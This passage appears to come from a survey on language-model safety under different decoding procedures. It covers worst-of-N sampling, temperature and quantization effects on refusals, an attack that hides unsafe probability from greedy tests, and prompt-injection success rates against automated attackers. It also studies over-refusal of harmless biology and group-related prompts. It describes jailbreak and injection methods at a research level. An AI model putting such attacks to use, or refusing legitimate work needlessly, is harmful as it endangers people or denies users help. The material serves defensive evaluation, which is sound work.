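Max-min selects refusal. Minimax regret selects the varied policy, even though an attacker with 200 draws will almost certainly get a dangerous answer from it. As with the safe policy and the gamble, minimax regret accepts a poor result under the procedure where the choice of policy affects the reward least. Here, the reward for a dangerous answer is only 0.2 below the reward for a refusal. If it were −0.5, minimax regret would select the standard policy, and at −1 it would select refusal. Max-min selects refusal in all three cases. Minimax regret is therefore suitable for safety only if the reward reflects how bad the harm would be.

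### Two warnings from robust classification

Caution can also take effort without bringing any benefit. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) studies DRO for classifiers that are scored only as right or wrong on each example. The adversary reweights the examples within a KL ball or a similar set. Hu and colleagues proved that the worst-case error rate rises with the ordinary error rate until it reaches 100%. Both criteria therefore rank classifiers in the same order, so DRO selects the classifier that best fits the training distribution. They attribute this to the all-or-nothing loss and to a set that allows too many kinds of change.

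When each response to a single request is either harmful or harmless, a policy's harm rate under worst-of-N rises with its harm rate per draw, so training for worst-of-N ranks policies in the same order as ordinary training. The ranking can change with more than one request. Suppose one policy has a harm rate of 0.5% on each of two requests, and another has 0% on the first and 1.2% on the second. The first policy is safer on average for single draws. Under worst-of-200, its average harm rate is 63%, compared with 46% for the second, so worst-case training would favor the second policy and accept more harm on one request to prevent it on the other.

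*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) later reported a further obstacle, which is that large neural networks can fit all their training data perfectly. The worst group's training loss is then already close to zero, so group DRO has nothing to improve, although the model may still do badly on new examples from that group. Stronger regularization or early stopping solved this and raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) examines the failure in reweighting methods more broadly (ERM is ordinary training on the average loss).

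Robustness to one kind of attack can also reduce robustness to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a task with one strong clue and many weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue withstands small changes to every clue but fails if an attacker changes the strong one a lot. A classifier that adds up the weak clues withstands that large change but fails if an attacker changes every clue slightly. For suitable attack strengths, every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

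On real images, models trained on the worst of several attacks usually had 5% to 10% more errors than models trained for each attack alone. The worst result was on handwritten digits, where a model trained against three kinds of noise reached only 52% accuracy. It had seemed more robust because its gradients misled gradient-based attacks, but other attacks exposed the weakness. Tramèr and Boneh also show that an attacker who combines a small rotation with a little noise can fool a model that withstands each separately. A list of inference procedures should therefore include combinations, such as high temperature with many draws.

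*RAMP* (2024) confirms that training on the worst attack in a set improves accuracy against the whole set but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Gemma showed a similar trade-off under worst-insertion training.

### Better results on the worst prompts

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, report improving robustness without lowering average performance. They build on a training method in which a model competes against itself and a preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer each response. Ordinary training maximizes the average chance of winning. Their risk-sensitive games use CVaR or an entropic risk measure to give more weight to the opponent's responses against which the model does worst.

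In the tests, a response won if it was both preferred and safer. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive model won 37.1% of comparisons, while its ordinary counterpart won 27.1%. This tail consists of difficult prompts, not rare responses to one prompt, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform under worst-of-N.

The gain is also uncertain, since the test used 100 prompts and the reported spreads are 9.5 and 12.3 points. On the prompts with the most severe safety violations, three of the five risk-sensitive models did slightly worse in the tail than the ordinary model. Horwitz and colleagues found that average performance held up, with no significant drop in how often people would prefer the responses and a rise of 1 to 3 points in safety win rates.

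The drawback may be less variety. The risk-sensitive models' response scores had three to five times lower variance than those of the starting model and an earlier method. Horwitz and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the models more predictable, but they did not test its effect with best-of-N. If scores are roughly normally distributed, such a drop would cut the benefit of best-of-4 over a single draw by about half.

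### When caution is worth its price

The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that some harm is irreversible. A developer can relax a refusal later but cannot take back instructions for a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic, although it expected to frustrate many legitimate users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one independent tester saw the system switch to a weaker model on about 8% of tasks, mostly in science, and that another recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic reports that the safeguards of the later Fable 5.1 block fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's did at launch, even with a wide safety margin for cybersecurity.

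Another reason for caution is that attackers adapt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that they typically find new ways around defenses that used to work. Both arguments are stronger when the weights are published, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights when a new attack appears.

However, caution makes the model less useful to harmless users every day, while its benefit depends on attacks that may never come. Suppose the painkiller figures applied to a biology question whose dangerous answers do harm only when an attacker gets them. If one person in 10,000 who asks it is an attacker with 200 draws, refusing is better on average than the standard policy only if a dangerous answer is at least 5,700 times as bad as a perfect answer is good. That ratio is plausible for help with a biological weapon but not for an insulting joke. Refusing also achieves little if the attacker can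 get the same answer from another model.

Cautious models can also refuse harmless prompts more often when they mention certain groups. In a hate speech test, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

A trainer can be more cautious about some requests than others. When the objective takes the minimum separately for each prompt, the set it minimizes over can allow for thousands of draws on requests about weapons and only one on requests for a recipe. This limits the drawbacks of caution to areas where harm would be irreversible, provided the model can recognize a dangerous request when an attacker disguises it.

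## Whether safety carries over between decoding settings

Developers usually test a model's safety at one decoding setting, but other people may run it at many. The simplest way to check whether safety carries over is to keep the model fixed, vary the decoding setting, and count how often the model still refuses harmful requests.

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (ICLR 2024) found that varying only the decoding settings raised attack success from 0% to more than 95% across 11 open models, including Llama 2. The paper also reports that alignment training over many generation strategies made the attack less effective. Qi and colleagues later used the same kind of attack to test recovery training.

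### Temperature and random seeds

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each (a seed determines the random numbers used in sampling). A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows how often a request received more than one label:

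| Model | Greedy | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The last column would be higher than the others even if temperature had no effect, because 20 responses have more chances to differ than five.

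Labels changed more often at higher temperatures, but full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0. Larsen suggests that this temperature may produce more incoherent answers, which don't count as compliance. A tester who looked only at average compliance would call temperature 1.0 the safest setting.

Many of the changed labels do not indicate a safety failure. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of requests with changed labels falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests about self-harm were the most stable, and requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, probably because it is unclear whether answering them is harmful.

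Hardware and the judge also contribute. Greedy decoding should always give the same text, but Qwen2.5 produced five identical responses for only 17.6% of requests, probably because of tiny rounding differences. For 9 of the 154 requests with five identical responses, the judge still gave those responses mixed labels.

After these corrections, the model still complied fully at least once in 20 responses for 454 of the 3,504 pairs of model and request (13%). For half of those pairs, an attacker would need two attempts or fewer on average. Twenty responses would miss most of the rare harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found with 10,000.

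The effect of temperature on average harm also depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that switching from greedy decoding to temperature 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones.

### Stable averages and unstable decisions

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) varied temperature together with quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization changes the policy itself, but whoever runs a downloaded model can choose both. The study covered nine models, three precision levels and six temperatures from 0 to 1. It collected about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations, and six models judged them.

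Rounding weights to four bits left attack success unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperature often changed average attack success only modestly but made individual decisions much less stable. At temperature 1.0, the paper's measure of changed decisions reached 53.0% in the worst case. Combining low precision with high temperature usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

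An average can stay the same while the risk from repeated attempts doubles. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests under two settings:

| Setting | Requests that can produce harm | Chance of harm on each | Harm with one attempt | Harm within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 20 | 50% | 10% | 20% |

Ten requests have become safer under B and ten others more dangerous. These changes cancel out in the average when each request gets one response, but an attacker who tries ten times can exploit them.

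Similarly, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

However, changed decisions alone don't prove that a setting is more dangerous. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, first measured how often labels change when a model is barely altered. Eight-bit copies of three small models assigned nearly the same probabilities to text as the originals. With greedy decoding and a forced compliant opening, the judge's labels still changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests. Changes in the two directions nearly canceled out, so the overall harm rates moved by at most 1.2 percentage points.

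Reducing models to four-bit precision sometimes produced a real change in safety. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of new jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at four bits. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on those prompts, but when its responses were forced to begin compliantly, it continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases at four bits, up from 18.0% at full precision. Testing only with jailbreak prompts or only with forced openings would have missed one of these changes.

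Kaya then added random errors of the same size to the weights and found that their average effect was close to zero. The pattern of the rounding errors therefore mattered more than their size. Another common four-bit format shifted neither model, so a safety result for one compressed copy may not hold for another.

Compressing the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results that the model reuses for each new token, can also weaken refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested this on eleven models. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%. A setting could therefore pass an ordinary quality check and still remove many refusals. No cache precision was safe for every model.

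### What a greedy test cannot detect

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so its output doesn't show how likely the other tokens were. This can hide weaknesses in Booster, a defense that developers apply once, during alignment training, to make refusals harder to remove by later fine-tuning on harmful data. *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* (ICML 2026) reports that after such fine-tuning, a model defended with Booster can look safe under greedy decoding but fail under sampling. The attack moves probability from refusal tokens to compliant ones without changing which token is most likely.

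Suppose the first token is either "Sorry", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure", which leads to a harmful answer. The attack lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.95 to 0.55 and raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.05 to 0.45.

| Procedure | Harmful before the attack | Harmful after it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |
| One sample, τ = 0.5 | 0.3% | 40% |
| One sample, τ = 1 | 5% | 45% |
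| One sample, τ = 2 | 19% | 47% |
| At least one of ten samples, τ = 1 | 40% | 99.7% |

Greedy tests would never reveal the change, because "Sorry" is always the more likely token. Someone who can read the model's probabilities would see it without sampling. But when the harmful answer branches off later in the response, the first token's probability isn't enough to reveal it.

According to the paper, Booster misses this shift because it checks tokens one at a time and looks only one step ahead in the attack, while the probability falls over many steps. The proposed remedy limits this decline over the whole attack by acting during fine-tuning, and it consistently reduced harmful answers under sampling. But it lacks Booster's advantage of being a one-time measure, and it requires control over the fine-tuning, which a company offering fine-tuning as a service has but a developer that publishes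 weights does not.

### Fixing the decoder instead of the model

A company that controls decoding can use sampling and still keep the refusals the model gives under greedy decoding. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), the system starts each response greedily and compares its opening with a list of known refusal phrases. If the text stays compatible with a refusal, the system returns the greedy response. Otherwise it discards the greedy text and samples from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.

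They tested seven models on 2,650 prompts at temperature 2.0, with a filter that removes implausible tokens. Ordinary sampling preserved an average of 91.9% of the refusals that greedy decoding gave, and the new method preserved 98.3%. The benefit was larger over repeated attempts. Among prompts that a model refused greedily, the share with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples was:

| Procedure | Range across the seven models |
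|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 14.5% to 38.2% |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 1.5% to 11.9% |

Once the system recognizes a refusal, asking again doesn't help an attacker, because the system returns the same greedy response each time. The remaining failures come mostly from refusals whose wording is not on the list. For Qwen2.5-7B, the system missed 20.3% of greedy refusals and sampled a new response instead. About a fifth of those new responses were not refusals, which accounts for a failure rate of about 4%.

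The typical delay for prompts the model didn't refuse was only 2% to 4%, because a few tokens usually show that no refusal is coming. At least 98.1% of these prompts kept ordinary high-temperature sampling, so the method loses little variety. Two filters that classify prompts before generation sent many more of these prompts to greedy decoding.

Some of the preserved refusals were unnecessary, since about half the test prompts were harmless. Howard and colleagues don't try to correct the model's greedy responses, so their method adds no protection when those responses are already harmful. The method would protect the model in the Booster example, where the model still refuses under greedy decoding, if the company running the fine-tuned model used it.

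Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without this check, just as they can leave out the checks that Zhang and colleagues add to decoding. The trainer can therefore remove ordinary sampling from the max-min problem's uncertainty set only for systems that enforce the check.

### More attempts and stronger attackers

Developers have begun to report attack success by number of attempts in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Most of these figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads during a task. If the attack succeeds, the model does something the user did not ask for, such as sending private messages to the attacker. The attempts may use different hidden instructions, so repeated attempts are a broader test than drawing several responses to one prompt.

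The table compares measured success with what would be expected if every case had the same chance of failure and attempts were independent. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, and the last two from Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Expected with equal chances |
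|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 | 1.5% |

The measured figures are lower because some cases are much easier to attack than others. Further attempts on easy cases add little, and many hard cases don't fail on any attempt. Applying the worst-of-N formula to an average rate therefore overstates how many cases will eventually fail, but it understates the risk in the easy ones.

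The benchmarks also changed between rows, so the table isn't a ranking. In July, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts. The September figure of 4.8% came from a test with a larger set of attacks and scenarios, which also included a fallback system in which a safety filter can pass a request to an older model.

Results can differ even more between environments. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

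The strength of the attacker can matter more than the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It later repeated the test with an attacker it had trained for longer on more varied attacks. These are the September results with reasoning switched on and without filters designed to detect prompt injection:

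| Model | First attacker: attempts | First attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 seemed safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but did worse against the second. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates in both tests, but the stronger attacker still succeeded against it in 36 of 40 scenarios.

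The Fable 5.1 figures are harder to interpret because a filter sent some requests to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, the filter redirected about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through that older model rather than the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 might not have withstood the redirected requests, since they may have been the more dangerous ones. But the result shows that testing one model can miss failures in the system that delivers the responses.

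Filters that inspect incoming text for hidden instructions reduced the attacker's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded in 36 scenarios. Anthropic regards this test as highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used for scoring, and real attackers would risk detection by trying so often. The figures predate the newer model described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

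### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This gives a model more chances to recognize a dangerous request, but also to reason its way into complying.

Longer reasoning could make a model either more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time when it answers immediately. When it reasons first, it can switch at each step between planning to refuse and planning to comply. If it switches from refusal to compliance with probability 1% per step and back with probability 9%, it will comply about 10% of the time after long reasoning. If those probabilities are instead 0.1% and 4.9%, it will comply about 2% of the time.

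The September system card also gives mixed evidence. It compares the same models with reasoning on and off and corrects an earlier error, in which some runs labeled "without thinking" had reasoning switched on. The figures are the share of prompt injection attempts that succeeded without the special filters:

| Test | Opus 5, reasoning on | Opus 5, off | Sonnet 5, reasoning on | Sonnet 5, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
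| Coding, first attacker | 2.68% | 3.61% | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Graphical interface | 0.18% | 3.57% | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Reasoning lowered the rate in four of the six comparisons and raised it in two. The coding results for Opus 5 are harder to interpret because the fallback model answered many of its requests. For Sonnet 5, reasoning halved the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 40 to 36.

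Reasoning had the opposite effect on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's July tests of web browsing, attacks on it succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with reasoning and 17.8% without. These comparisons switch reasoning on or off, so they don't show the effect of longer reasoning.

Decoding settings can still make a reasoning model less safe after safety training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models to decide whether a request is safe before they start reasoning. Attacks on the trained models still generally succeeded more often as temperature, top-p and top-k increased. Temperature had the largest effect, with attack success rising sharply above 0.8 on a benchmark of jailbreak prompts.

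### Designing a transfer test

To measure transfer, a tester needs decoding procedures that were not used in training. Temperature 0.5 is a weak test for a model trained at 0.3 and 0.7. A stronger test would hold out a whole type of procedure, for example by training at several temperatures and testing with forced openings or many samples per prompt.

The tester should also train a comparison model directly on the held-out procedure. Suppose attacks under that procedure succeed 40% of the time before training, 10% after training on other procedures, and 6% after training on the procedure itself. Training on other procedures then lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points, which is 88% of the 34-point reduction from direct training. Without the comparison model, the tester could not tell whether the remaining 10% success rate is due to poor transfer or to a procedure that is hard to defend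 against.

The number of samples should depend on the question. Larsen recommends three responses per prompt at low temperatures and ten when combining temperatures, because more samples usually don't change the majority label. But a majority label doesn't show the rare failures an attacker wants. Ten responses that are all harmless are still consistent with a harm rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in N, a tester needs about 3N responses to the request, all of them harmless.

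A transfer test should report the worst result as well as the average, but the worst measured result can be too high by chance. Suppose 20 procedures all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and the tester measures each on a separate set of 100 requests. The highest measured rate will typically be about 16%. The tester should therefore identify the worst procedure on one set of requests and measure it again on another.

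Kaya's experiment shows why this second measurement matters. On the first 200 jailbreak prompts, the apparent rise in four-bit Qwen3-4B's compliance was about as large as the apparent drop in Llama's. On 400 new prompts, the Qwen3 shift was only 3.8 points and no longer statistically significant, while the Llama shift persisted. Comparing each result with that of an almost unchanged copy, as Kaya did with the eight-bit models, also helps separate real effects from noise.

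Finally, the opponent should be able to choose the procedure after seeing the trained model and adjust it in response to failures. The tester can let the opponent practice on one set of requests, then score it on new ones with a fixed number of draws. The tester has to train a new opponent for each new model, because an opponent that learned only from older models may miss weaknesses specific to the new one.
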